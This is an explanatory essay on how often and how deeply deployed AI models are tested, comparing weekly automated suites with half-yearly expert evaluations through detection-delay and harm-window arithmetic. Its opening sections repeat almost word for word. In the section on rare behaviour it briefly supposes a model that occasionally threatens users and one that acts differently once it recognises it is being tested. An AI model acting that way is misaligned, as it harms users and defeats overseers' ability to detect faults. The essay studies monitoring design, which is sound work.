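# Frequent cheap tests versus rare thorough evaluations of AI systems

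## What is being compared?

Developers, customers and regulators keep testing AI systems after release, partly because a system can change and partly because earlier tests may have missed something. They can choose between cheap, automatic, shallow tests that a team can run as often as it likes and much deeper tests that are slow and expensive, so they happen rarely. How far many cheap tests can replace a few expensive ones is partly a question of probability, and the answer affects both safety and spending.

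A hypothetical company sells access to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, and tests it in two ways. Every Monday, an automated suite sends the model 500 prompts and scores the answers, giving the team a result within an hour. Twice a year, in January and July, outside specialists spend four weeks trying to draw out the worst the model can do. They give it tools and long tasks, rework their instructions until they get its best performance, and read the transcripts themselves. All the numbers in this example are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements from a real system.

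The Monday suite is a *probe*, meaning a cheap, quick, imperfect test that a team can repeat often. (Machine-learning researchers also use the word for a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the "linear probe", but here it always means a test.) The January and July exercise is a *thorough evaluation*, meaning a costly, slow, in-depth assessment, usually with experts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tests for severe risks, makes much the same distinction between automated "scalable evaluations" and expert "deep dives".

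Both tests are meant to detect a *fault*, which may be a dangerous capability, a bad behaviour or a decline in reliability. A test's *sensitivity* is the probability that running it once flags a fault that is present. Suppose an update on 1 February leaves the model with a habit of writing login pages that have a security hole. The suite contains only a few coding prompts, and its sensitivity to this fault is 10% in any one week. The specialists ask for whole applications and then attack them, and their sensitivity is 90%. Sensitivity depends on the fault, so the same suite might catch a collapse in arithmetic nine times in ten. If none of its 500 prompts could reveal a particular fault, the suite has zero sensitivity to it. This is a *blind spot*, and repeating the suite will not remove it.

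Tests can also flag problems that don't exist. On a model with no problems, the suite raises a flag in 1% of its runs because of a scoring error or an unlucky batch of answers. At 52 runs a year, this *false positive rate* produces about one false alarm every two years. The specialists check each finding by hand before they report it, so their false positive rate is close to zero.

Medical researchers have counted both kinds of error on a large scale. *The Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS)*, a study of the Dutch breast cancer screening programme, covers 93,793 examinations in the Amsterdam region. Of the 738 examinations of women who had breast cancer, 485 led to a referral, a sensitivity of 66%. Of the 93,055 examinations of women without it, 1,060 led to a referral, a false positive rate of just over 1%. Even at that rate, more than two in three referrals were false alarms,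 because examinations of women without cancer outnumbered those of women with it by more than a hundred to one.

Waiting is not enough to produce such a table for an AI system, because a missed fault in a model may leave no record, whereas a missed cancer usually surfaces eventually. The direct way to measure a test's sensitivity is therefore to put a fault into a model on purpose, called a *planted fault*, and count how often the test flags it.

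Neither rate accounts for time, and the weekly schedule is meant to find faults sooner. The *detection delay* runs from when a fault appears to when someone knows about it. If the suite first flags the login pages on the fifth Monday and an engineer confirms the problem that Wednesday, the delay is about five weeks. An unread flag on a dashboard does not end the delay. If the company had relied on the specialists alone, they would have started in July and reported at the end of the month, a delay of almost six months, and there would still have been a one-in-ten chance that they missed the hole. With a sensitivity of 10%, however, the suite could well have needed fifteen weeks instead of five.

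Whether five weeks is good enough depends on the *harm window*, the time after a fault appears during which finding it still prevents the harm. Suppose the company's customers take eight weeks to review and publish the code the model writes for them. Anyone who learns of the hole in that time can have it repaired before an attacker reaches it, so the harm window is eight weeks. Other windows are far shorter. One of OpenAI's criteria for choosing which capabilities to track most closely is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. For such a capability, the window closes with the first serious misuse, and no later test, however sensitive, can prevent that first harm.

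### From one test to a testing programme

Sensitivity is a property of a single test. What the company wants to know is a property of its whole testing programme, meaning the tests, their schedule and the people who act on the results: how soon, and how surely, will it find a fault? Write *D* for the detection delay and *W* for the harm window. The quantity of interest is then

P(*D* ≤ *W*),

the probability that someone knows of the fault before the window closes. The 10% and the 90% both enter into this, but so do the interval between tests, the time it takes to confirm a flag, and whether a flag leads to *escalation*, that is, to a thorough evaluation outside the normal schedule. The average delay is not a good substitute. Some faults a programme never finds, and an average over the ones it did find leaves those out.

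Cancer screening researchers already distinguish these levels. *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection*, a review of how screening programmes count the cases they find, separates test sensitivity, which covers the screening or reference test alone, from episode sensitivity, which covers the screening test, any triage and the reference tests that follow. Programme sensitivity covers everyone invited, including people who never came. These distinctions apply fairly directly to the Monday suite. A run may fail to raise a flag, an engineer may dismiss a correct flag, or the fault may be in a version of the model that the suite never tests.

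A company's chatbot and the programming interface it sells to other developers may run different versions of a model, with different instructions and safety filters. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored what nine AI providers disclose and found that outsiders cannot see these differences. Of the seven providers that offered both products, none disclosed which dated version was behind its chatbot. Someone who tests only the programming interface may therefore miss the system that chatbot users get.

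The same test can also yield different figures depending on how long one keeps counting. *Sensitivity of latex agglutination faecal occult blood test in the Florence District* gives results for a bowel cancer programme that looked for traces of blood in stool samples. The programme's sensitivity was 82.9% over one year and 71.5% over two. Over the longer period, more cancers came to light between screens (16 against 6), and those count as misses. The method of counting matters nearly as much. The Florence researchers compared the cancers that surfaced between screens with the number expected in the general population. The traditional method, which divides the cancers found by screening by all the cancers found, would have given 91.6% and 80.3%. They distrust it because screening also picks up slow cancers that would probably not have surfaced within two years anyway. A company that counts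 every oddity its test suite flags as a fault caught in time is likely to overestimate the suite's sensitivity in the same way.

### Three kinds of fault

Repeating a test helps detect some kinds of faults more than others, and much of the disagreement about cheap testing comes from people having different kinds in mind.

Some capabilities grow gradually, as when a model gets better at breaking into computer systems over months of training. The fault doesn't appear on any single day, but the skill becomes dangerous beyond a certain level. In August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations of Astra, an unreleased model, and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A capability can also grow while the model stays the same, because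 users find better tools and instructions for it. For this reason, OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. A probe's sensitivity to a growing capability starts near zero and rises, so a run of early passes is weak evidence about the next result. A probe that returns a score, rather than just a pass or a fail, may show the trend before the capability reaches the dangerous level.

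Other faults appear suddenly, after an update. In three incidents in 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, received a version with an altered system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation). According to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the company blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Tests run before an update cannot detect a fault that it introduces, so the specialists' January report would not cover a fault introduced on 1 February.

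Weekly repetition can add less than it seems to. If the suite sends the same 500 prompts each Monday and the model answers them in much the same way, the second run will tend to miss whatever the first one missed. Because of these *correlated misses*, ten runs can be much less likely to catch a problem than ten independent tests. Aggregate scores can also hide regressions that tests aimed at particular areas of risk uncover, as *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) found when comparing several versions of language models. The paper's evidence is exploratory, but the mechanism is easy to believe, because a handful of bad login pages hardly moves an average over 500 answers.

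A third sort of behaviour is present all the time and seldom shows. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different days. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, give this variability as one reason why testing before release is not enough. Suppose the model threatens its user once in every 5,000 answers. A run of 500 prompts then has a chance of

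1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^500 ≈ 9.5%

of showing the behaviour at least once. A team that sampled 12,000 answers would have a chance of about 91%. In this case the advantage of the larger test is just its size, and repetition does what one would hope, since each run draws a fresh sample.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, that the scoring program recognises threats, and that the behaviour is random. But a behaviour can be equally rare among users because it depends on a certain phrase, or on the model recognising that it is dealing with a user and not a test (known as *evaluation awareness*). If the suite never reproduces that condition, the true figure is zero, not 9.5%. A tester cannot tell from a long run of clean results alone whether a behaviour is random and rare or depends on a condition missing from the suite.

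### Why the choice arises now

Rare, thorough evaluations made sense when a model stayed the same between major releases, but models increasingly change in between. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its testing has to keep up. Models already in use also change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, new system prompts and quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save money, among these changes. Any of them can cause *drift*, a change in a system's behaviour over time, whether intended or not.

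A model's name does not reliably show whether the model has changed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases of the underlying model in nineteen months. Most of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish substantial safety evaluations, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model on sale was the one evaluated.

Chauvin and colleagues tried to measure how often such changes go unannounced, using a very cheap test. Once an hour, for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the first fragment of its reply. These probabilities vary a little from hour to hour, so the researchers compared each day's values with the next day's and flagged only large jumps. They counted 37 suspected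 changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes were spread evenly, about one endpoint in three would change between a January evaluation and a July one.

I would not rely too heavily on that figure. No provider confirmed a change, and 34 of the 37 apparent changes involved open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and serve. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes.

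## What is being compared?

Developers, customers and regulators keep testing AI systems after release, partly because a system can change and partly because earlier tests may have missed something. They can use cheap, automatic, shallow tests that a team can run as often as it likes, or much deeper evaluations that are slow and expensive and so happen rarely. How far many cheap tests can replace a few expensive ones is a practical question about safety and money, and partly a question of probability.

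A hypothetical company sells access to a language model. Every Monday, an automated test suite sends the model 500 prompts and scores its answers, which gives the team a result within an hour. Every January and July, the company also brings in outside specialists, who spend four weeks trying to draw out the worst the model can do. They give it tools and long tasks, rework their instructions until they get its best performance, and read the transcripts themselves. All the numbers in this example are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

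The Monday suite is a *probe*, meaning a cheap, quick, imperfect test that a team can repeat often. (Machine-learning researchers also use "probe" for a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the "linear probe", but here it only means a test.) The January and July exercise is a *thorough evaluation*, meaning a costly, slow, in-depth assessment, usually with experts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the developer of ChatGPT tests for severe risks, makes much the same distinction between automated "scalable evaluations" and expert "deep dives".

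Both tests look for a *fault*, which may be a dangerous capability, a bad behaviour or a decline in reliability. Suppose an update on 1 February leaves the model with a habit of writing login pages that have a security hole. The suite contains only a few coding prompts, so it has a 10% chance of flagging this habit in any one week. A test's *sensitivity* is the probability that it flags a fault that is present, so the suite's sensitivity here is 10%. The specialists ask for whole applications and then attack them, and their sensitivity is 90%. Sensitivity varies with the fault, and the same suite might catch a collapse in arithmetic nine times in ten. If none of its 500 prompts could reveal a particular fault, its sensitivity to that fault is zero. This is a *blind spot*, and repeating the suite will not remove it.

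The suite also flags a problem in 1% of its runs on models that have none, because of a scoring error or an unlucky batch of answers. This is its *false positive rate*, and at 52 runs a year it produces about one false alarm every two years. The specialists check each finding by hand before they report it, so their false positive rate is close to zero.

Medical researchers have counted both kinds of error on a large scale. *The Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS)*, a study of the Dutch breast cancer screening programme, covers 93,793 examinations in the Amsterdam region. Of the 738 examinations of women who had breast cancer, 485 led to a referral, a sensitivity of 66%. Of the 93,055 examinations of women without it, 1,060 led to a referral, a false positive rate of just over 1%. More than two in three referrals were still false alarms, because examinations of women without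 cancer outnumbered the others by more than a hundred to one.

A missed cancer often shows up later, but a missed fault in an AI model may leave no record, so we can't count a test's misses simply by waiting. The direct way to measure the test's sensitivity is to put a fault into a model on purpose (a *planted fault*) and count how often the test flags it.

Neither rate measures how soon a fault is found, which a weekly schedule should improve. The *detection delay* is the time from when a fault appears to when someone knows of it. If the suite first flags the login pages on the fifth Monday and an engineer confirms the problem that Wednesday, the delay is about five weeks. An unread flag on a dashboard does not end the delay. If the company had relied on the specialists alone, they would have started in July and reported at the end of the month, a delay of almost six months, with a one-in-ten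 chance of missing the hole. But with a sensitivity of 10%, the suite could well have needed fifteen weeks instead of five.

Whether five weeks is good enough depends on the *harm window*, the period after a fault appears during which finding it can still prevent the harm. Suppose the company's customers take eight weeks to review and publish the code that the model writes for them. Anyone who learns of the hole in that time can repair it before an attacker reaches it, so the harm window is eight weeks. Other windows are far shorter. OpenAI chooses which capabilities to track most closely partly by whether the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. For such a capability, the window closes with the first serious misuse, and a later test can't prevent that harm, however sensitive it is.

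### From one test to a testing programme

Sensitivity is a property of a single test. What the company wants to know is a property of its whole testing programme, meaning the tests, their schedule and the people who act on the results: how soon, and how surely, will it find a fault? Write *D* for the detection delay and *W* for the harm window. The quantity of interest is then

P(*D* ≤ *W*),

the probability that someone knows of the fault before the window closes. The 10% and the 90% both enter into this, but so do the interval between tests, the time it takes to confirm a flag, and whether a flag leads to *escalation*, that is, to a thorough evaluation outside the normal schedule. The average delay is not a good substitute. Some faults a programme never finds, and an average over the ones it did find leaves those out.

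Cancer screening researchers already distinguish these levels. *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection*, a review of how screening programmes count the cases they find, separates test sensitivity, which covers the screening or reference test alone, from episode sensitivity, which covers the screening test together with any triage and the reference tests that follow. Programme sensitivity covers everyone invited, including people who never came. The same distinctions apply fairly directly to the Monday suite. A run may fail to raise a flag, an engineer may dismiss a correct flag, or the fault may be in a version of the model that the suite never tests.

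A provider's chatbot and the programming interface it sells to other developers may run different versions of a model, with different instructions and safety filters, and outsiders may never hear of it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored nine AI providers on what they disclose. Of the seven to which the question applied, none disclosed which dated version was behind its chatbot. Someone who tests only the programming interface may therefore miss the version that chatbot users get.

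The same test can also appear more or less sensitive depending on how long one keeps counting misses. *Sensitivity of latex agglutination faecal occult blood test in the Florence District* reports that a bowel cancer programme testing stool samples for traces of blood had a programme sensitivity of 82.9% over one year and 71.5% over two. The figure fell because more cancers came to light between screens over the longer period, 16 against 6, and those count as misses. The method of counting matters nearly as much. The Florence researchers compared the cancers that surfaced between screens with the number expected in the general population. The traditional method, which divides the cancers found by screening by all the cancers found, would have given 91.6% and 80.3%. They distrust it because screening also picks up slow cancers that would probably not have surfaced within two years anyway.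 A company that counts every oddity its test suite flags as a fault caught in time is likely to overstate the suite's sensitivity in the same way.

### Three kinds of fault

Repeating a test is worth more against some faults than against others, so it matters which kind of fault one has in mind.

Some capabilities grow gradually. A model may get better at breaking into computer systems over months of training, so the fault doesn't appear on a single day, and the skill becomes dangerous only beyond a certain level. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, in Astra, a model then unreleased (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A capability can also grow while the model stays the same, because users find better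 tools and instructions for it. For this reason, OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what it can do. A probe's sensitivity to a growing capability starts near zero and rises, so early passes are weak evidence about the next result. A probe that returns a score, and not just a pass or a fail, may show the trend before the capability reaches the dangerous level.

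Other faults appear suddenly, after an update. In three such incidents in 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, received a version with an altered system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation). Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that Grok's developer blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Tests run before an update cannot detect a fault that the update introduces, so the specialists' report from January offers no protection against an update on 1 February.

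Ten weekly runs of the same suite can be worth much less than ten independent chances to catch a problem. If the suite sends the same 500 prompts each Monday and the model answers them in much the same way, the second run will tend to miss whatever the first one missed (*correlated misses*). Aggregate scores can also hide problems. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, tried out several versions of language models and found that tests aimed at particular areas of risk could uncover regressions that overall metrics missed. Their evidence is exploratory, but the finding is plausible because a few bad login pages hardly change an average over 500 answers.

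Then there is behaviour that is present all the time and seldom shows. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different days. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, give this variability as one reason why testing before release is not enough. Suppose the model threatens its user once in every 5,000 answers on average. A run of 500 prompts then has a chance of

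1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^500 ≈ 9.5%

of showing the behaviour at least once. A team that sampled 12,000 answers would have a chance of about 91%. In this case the advantage of the larger test is just its size, and repetition does what one would hope, since each run draws a fresh sample.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, that the scoring program recognises threats, and that the behaviour occurs at random. But a behaviour can be equally rare among users because it depends on a certain phrase, or on the model recognising that it is dealing with a user and not a test (researchers call such recognition *evaluation awareness*). If the suite never reproduces that condition, the 9.5% is really zero. A tester who has only a run of clean results cannot easily tell whether the behaviour is random or depends on a condition the suite lacks.

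### Why the choice arises now

Rare, thorough evaluations make less sense if models change between major releases, as they probably do today. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its testing had to keep up. Models already in use change too. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several kinds of change, including further training, new system prompts and quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save money. Any of these can cause *drift*, a change in a system's behaviour over time, whether intended or not.

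A model's name does not reliably show whether the model has changed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases of the underlying model in nineteen months. Seven of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model on sale was the one evaluated.

Chauvin and colleagues tried to measure how often such changes go unannounced, using a very cheap test. Once an hour, for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the first fragment of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly from hour to hour, so the researchers compared each day's values with the next day's and flagged only large jumps. They counted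 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes were spread evenly, about one endpoint in three would change between a January evaluation and a July one. That estimate needs some caution because no provider confirmed a change, 34 of the 37 suspected changes involved open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and serve, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none.

At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, this hourly check costs $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for running a 100-question algebra test every hour. But the check is very shallow, because a jump in the probabilities shows only that something has changed, not what changed or whether the change is a fault.

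A thorough evaluation can hardly be repeated after every update, because it relies on specialists whom organisations find hard to hire. It may involve deliberate attacks by human experts or laboratory work in biology. Rao and colleagues drew on workshops held in 2025 with more than 250 people from government, industry and research. Participants remarked that third-party evaluations are often one-off events. They also asked how often systems should be monitored and how to balance automated testing against human experts. Rao and colleagues list both as open questions.

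## How quickly do repeated weak tests find a fault?

The Monday suite has 26 chances to catch a fault in the half-year between two visits by the specialists. How much the repeated runs help depends on whether their misses have a common cause. The simplest starting assumption is that they don't, so a miss this week doesn't change the odds of catching the fault next week.

Suppose an update introduces a fault that stays in the model until someone removes it. If one run of a test flags the fault with probability *s*, the run misses it with probability 1 − *s*. With independent misses, *n* runs all miss it with probability (1 − *s*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one of them flags it is

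1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

The suite had a 10% chance of flagging the insecure login pages in any one week. Another fault might be a little easier for both tests to catch, with a sensitivity of 20% for the suite and 95% for the specialists. Four weekly runs of the suite would find this fault with a probability of 59%, and ten runs with a probability of 89%. The probability passes 95% on the fourteenth run, so a little over three months of weekly tests are about as likely to find the fault as one visit from the specialists. A suite with 10% sensitivity would need 29 runs to reach 95%, and one with 1% sensitivity would need 299, which would take nearly six years.

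### The average delay

To convert a number of runs into a delay, let *T* be the time between tests. If a fault appears at a random moment between two tests, the next test comes *T*/2 later on average. Engineers use the same figure for equipment that can fail unnoticed, such as a hospital's emergency generator, which may break down while idle. *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter on maintenance, derives this average for periodic checks that always detect an existing fault.

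If the test misses, the fault waits a full interval for the next attempt. Call the average number of tests needed *m*. There is always one test, and with probability 1 − *s* it misses and the tester is back at the start, so *m* = 1 + (1 − *s*)*m*, which gives *m* = 1/*s*. The first test comes after *T*/2 on average, and each of the remaining 1/*s* − 1 tests takes another *T*. The mean detection delay is therefore

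*T*/2 + *T*(1/*s* − 1) = *T*(1/*s* − 1/2),

plus the turnaround time, which is how long it takes to get a confirmed result from a test. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, modelled machines whose inspections can miss a breakdown, and their cost formula implies the same delay. They write it as *T*(1 + *b*)/(2(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the probability of a miss.

The weekly suite, with sensitivity *s* = 0.2, has a mean delay of 7 × (5 − 0.5) = 31.5 days. The specialists' evaluation, held every 182 days with *s* = 0.95, has a mean delay of about 101 days, roughly three times as long. The suite remains faster on average unless its sensitivity falls below about 0.07, where it misses the fault in roughly fourteen of every fifteen runs.

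Turnaround times widen the gap. The specialists need four weeks to report, while an engineer might take two days to confirm a flag from the suite, so the delays rise to about 129 days for the specialists and 33.5 days for the suite. Frequent tests can also be slow to produce results, especially when people score them. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in roughly fortnightly batches, and signed off half of the scores in a batch about seven days after the interview. If such a review never missed a fault, a fortnightly schedule would have a mean delay of seven days, and a week's turnaround would raise it to 14.

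Half the testing interval only approximates the average wait, though usually well. If faults occur at random about once every two years, the exact average wait for a half-yearly check is 95 days instead of 91. The error can be larger when the timing isn't random. For example, a company that releases its large updates just after each evaluation will wait nearly the whole 182 days for the next evaluation.

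### Finding the fault in time

Minimising the mean delay makes sense if each extra day does the same harm. Much of the engineering literature is about this case. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, for example, gives an explicit schedule for losses proportional to the time a failure goes undetected. But with a harm window of *W* = 30 days, detecting the fault on day 31 is no better than detecting it on day 300, so the quantity to calculate is P(*D* ≤ *W*), the probability of detecting the fault within the window.

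In any 30 days there are at least four Mondays. There is a fifth if the fault appears no more than two days before a run, which happens with probability 2/7. The suite with *s* = 0.2 therefore finds the fault in time with probability

1 − 0.8^4 × (1 − 2/7 × 0.2) ≈ 61%.

More generally, if the harm window *W* contains *k* whole intervals and a fraction *f* of another, the probability of detecting the fault within the window is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k* × (1 − *f s*). For the specialists, *k* is zero and *f* is 30/182, so their chance is 0.95 × 30/182, or about 16%. Their high sensitivity matters little here because most faults arise and do their damage between visits. Even if the specialists never missed a fault that was present, their chance would rise by less than one percentage point.

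The same formula gives the chance of finding a fault in time for other windows, and for a much weaker suite:

| Harm window | Weekly suite, *s* = 0.2 | Weekly suite, *s* = 0.05 | Half-yearly evaluation, *s* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| 30 days | 61% | 20% | 16% |
| 91 days | 95% | 49% | 48% |
| 182 days | over 99% | 74% | 95% |

The suite with 5% sensitivity has a mean delay of 136.5 days, more than a month longer than the evaluation's, but it finds slightly more faults within 30 days. A company that compared only the mean delays would therefore pick the wrong test for a short window. Within half a year the evaluation finds more faults, because the specialists have then had one chance to find nearly every fault, and they rarely miss.

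These figures leave out turnaround time, which uses up part of the 30 days. If the specialists take 28 days to report, they can only reveal a fault within 30 days if it appears in the last two days before they start, and their chance falls from 16% to about 1%. The suite needs two days for confirmation, which lowers its chance only slightly, to 59%. The 1% is too low, because specialists would presumably report something alarming before the four weeks were up. But a thorough evaluation on a fixed half-yearly schedule is still a poor defence against harm that arrives within a month.

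### Capabilities that grow

So far every run has had some chance of catching the fault, but this may not hold for a capability that grows gradually. Suppose the suite consists of short security exercises done without tools, and flags the model only if it solves the hardest of them. The specialists can recognise a dangerous skill while it is still weak, because they supply tools and help the model past trivial obstacles. Until the skill is strong enough for the suite to flag it, the suite's sensitivity is zero and repeating it does not improve the chance of detection.

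*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) builds a model of testing around this idea. In the model, dangerous capabilities lie on a single scale of severity, and a test aimed above the AI system's current level always fails to reveal a danger. A test that failed to reveal a danger last time is also assumed to fail again on a slightly better system. New information therefore comes only from tests aimed at levels the system has just reached.

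Bova and colleagues simulate a system that advances one unit per time step along a scale from 0 to 10, using numbers chosen for illustration. The evaluators want to know when it passes 5. Quadrupling the detection rate cuts the expected lag from 1.5 steps to 0.5. The researchers then make the tests sparser above level 6, as might happen if nobody had the resources to write harder ones. With the weaker set of tests, the chance of never noticing the crossing rises from just under 10% to 40%. But the average lag falls to 1.27 steps, because most late detections become misses, which the average excludes.

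The cost of a high threshold is easy to work out if the capability grows exponentially. Suppose it doubles every *d* days, the specialists notice it at some level *L*, and the suite notices it only at *r* times that level. Going from *L* to *rL* takes log2(*r*) doublings, so the suite starts *d* × log2(*r*) days behind. After that it has the advantage of a short interval. If each test always flags the capability once it is above that test's threshold, the mean delays, counted from the moment the capability reaches *L*, are

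suite: *d* × log2(*r*) + 3.5 days; specialists: 91 days.

They are equal when log2(*r*) = 87.5/*d*.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's original plot showed this length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). With this doubling time, *d* is a third of a year and the two delays are equal at *r* ≈ 1.65. If the specialists would notice the capability when the model can manage one-hour tasks, the suite has to detect it by the time the model can manage tasks of about 99 minutes. Adding the misses and turnaround times from the earlier example raises *r* only slightly, to about 1.72.

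A factor of 1.65 is a small margin for a cheap test. If the suite detected nothing until the model could handle four-hour tasks, which is two doublings or eight months, its mean delay would be almost 250 days, compared with 91 for the specialists. Running the suite every day instead of every Monday would save three of those days. Harder exercises or better tools would help far more, since halving the threshold saves four months.

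The break-even ratio depends heavily on how fast the capability grows. If the capability doubled every 30 days, the suite would keep its lead until its threshold was about 7.6 times the specialists'. METR (2026) also fitted a longer series of models, going back to GPT-2, and found a doubling time of 196 days. At that speed, the ratio falls to about 1.36.

Frequent tests find a fault sooner when it develops quickly relative to the interval between thorough tests, and more sensitive tests find it sooner when it develops slowly. Larremore, Wilder and colleagues (2021) argued in *Test sensitivity is secondary to frequency and turnaround time for COVID-19 screening* that a much less sensitive test detects a respiratory virus only slightly later, because the virus can grow a hundredfold in about a day. In the extreme case, a software update introduces the whole fault, which then crosses both detection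 thresholds at once, provided it is large enough for the suite to detect.

Products in use may well change in such jumps. Zhang and Esposito found that their interviewing agent's reliability changed noticeably even between the updates its developers had recorded. They estimated that after about five weeks, the uncertainty about its current reliability was as large as the biggest change they had seen from any update. The estimate is imprecise and rests on a few abrupt shifts, but if it is roughly right, a half-yearly evaluation of such an agent would be out of date for most of the time until the next one.

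### How far to trust the break-even ratio

The growth rate is the more robust of the two inputs. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would leave the break-even ratio between about 1.57 and 1.74. The horizons were much less robust, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

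If the same error affects both tests, it cancels out of the ratio *r*. But if different people timed the tasks in the two tests, the true ratio could be above 3 or below 1 when the estimate is 1.5. The company then couldn't tell which test would detect the capability first.

Equal ratios of task length may not even take equal amounts of time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares how long tasks take humans with how difficult they are for AI, using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human working time, difficulty for AI barely rises, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. A suite with too high a threshold would probably lose less time than the formula suggests in the flat region, and more above it.

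The four-month doubling time may also not apply to the capabilities that matter. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's newer results. According to Newsroom America, they show that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real research tasks AI can handle grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, the doubling time for such work is longer than four months, so a suite with a high threshold would lag even further behind and the case for thorough evaluations is stronger.

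### Where the models come from

Engineering research on this question goes back to a model that Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published in 1963. As Kaio and Osaki describe it, a machine starts working at time zero and eventually fails, but only an inspection can reveal the failure. Each inspection and each day of undetected failure costs money, and the problem is to find the inspection times that minimize the expected total cost. In the original version, inspections take no time and never miss a failure. Later researchers relaxed both conditions. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections*, for instance, covers tests that can fail and that take time to carry out.

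Medical statisticians have studied this problem in screening for disease. Zelen and Feinleib's *On the theory of screening for chronic diseases* (1969) divides a disease into a pre-clinical state, in which a test can find it early, and a clinical state, in which it would be found anyway. The *sojourn time* is how long a patient spends in the pre-clinical state, and the *lead time* is how much earlier the diagnosis comes because of screening. The paper covers only a single examination and leaves repeated screening for a later paper. Hanley, Liu and Saarela reproduce the 1969 paper's opening page in their 2016 lecture, *Fitting a Model of the Mortality Reductions Produced by One/Several Rounds*.

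Both terms apply fairly well to AI systems. If a test can detect a fault as soon as it appears, the harm window corresponds to the sojourn time, and the lead time is the part of the window left when someone finds the fault. A fault found on day 12 of a 30-day window leaves 18 days to fix it. The average lead time over all faults, counting those found too late as zero, is 10.6 days for the weekly suite in the example and 2.3 days for the half-yearly evaluation.

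Whether an interval between tests is long or short depends on the sojourn time. Cheung, Hutton and Brettschneider (2017), in *Review of sojourn time calculation models used in breast cancer screening*, explain that researchers first estimated it mainly to choose the time between screening rounds. They have to estimate it with a model because nobody can observe it directly. AI developers have an easier task when a fault arrives in an update, since they know the update's date, but they face the same difficulty as in cancer screening when a capability grew unnoticed.

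Zelen and Feinleib also considered diseases that never progress to the clinical state. The AI equivalent would be odd model behavior that never harms anyone. Finding it early would count as a success for the test but would prevent no harm.

### What the formulas assume

The arithmetic above rests on four main assumptions, and most of them flatter the frequent test.

- Misses are independent. With correlated misses, later runs add less than the formula implies.
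- Sensitivity is constant. The sensitivity of a medical test can vary a good deal from one group to another. Prevost et al. (1998), in *Estimating Sensitivity and Sojourn Time in Screening for Colorectal Cancer*, estimated about 75% for people aged 45 to 54 and 40% for those aged 65 to 74. An average conceals the cost of such variation. If the suite had 30% sensitivity to half of all faults and 10% to the rest, its average would still be 20%, but its mean delay would be 43 days instead of 31.5.
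- There are no false alarms. Kaio and Osaki analyse a version in which inspections can err in both directions, and there the inspections stop at the first flag, whether or not the machine has really failed.
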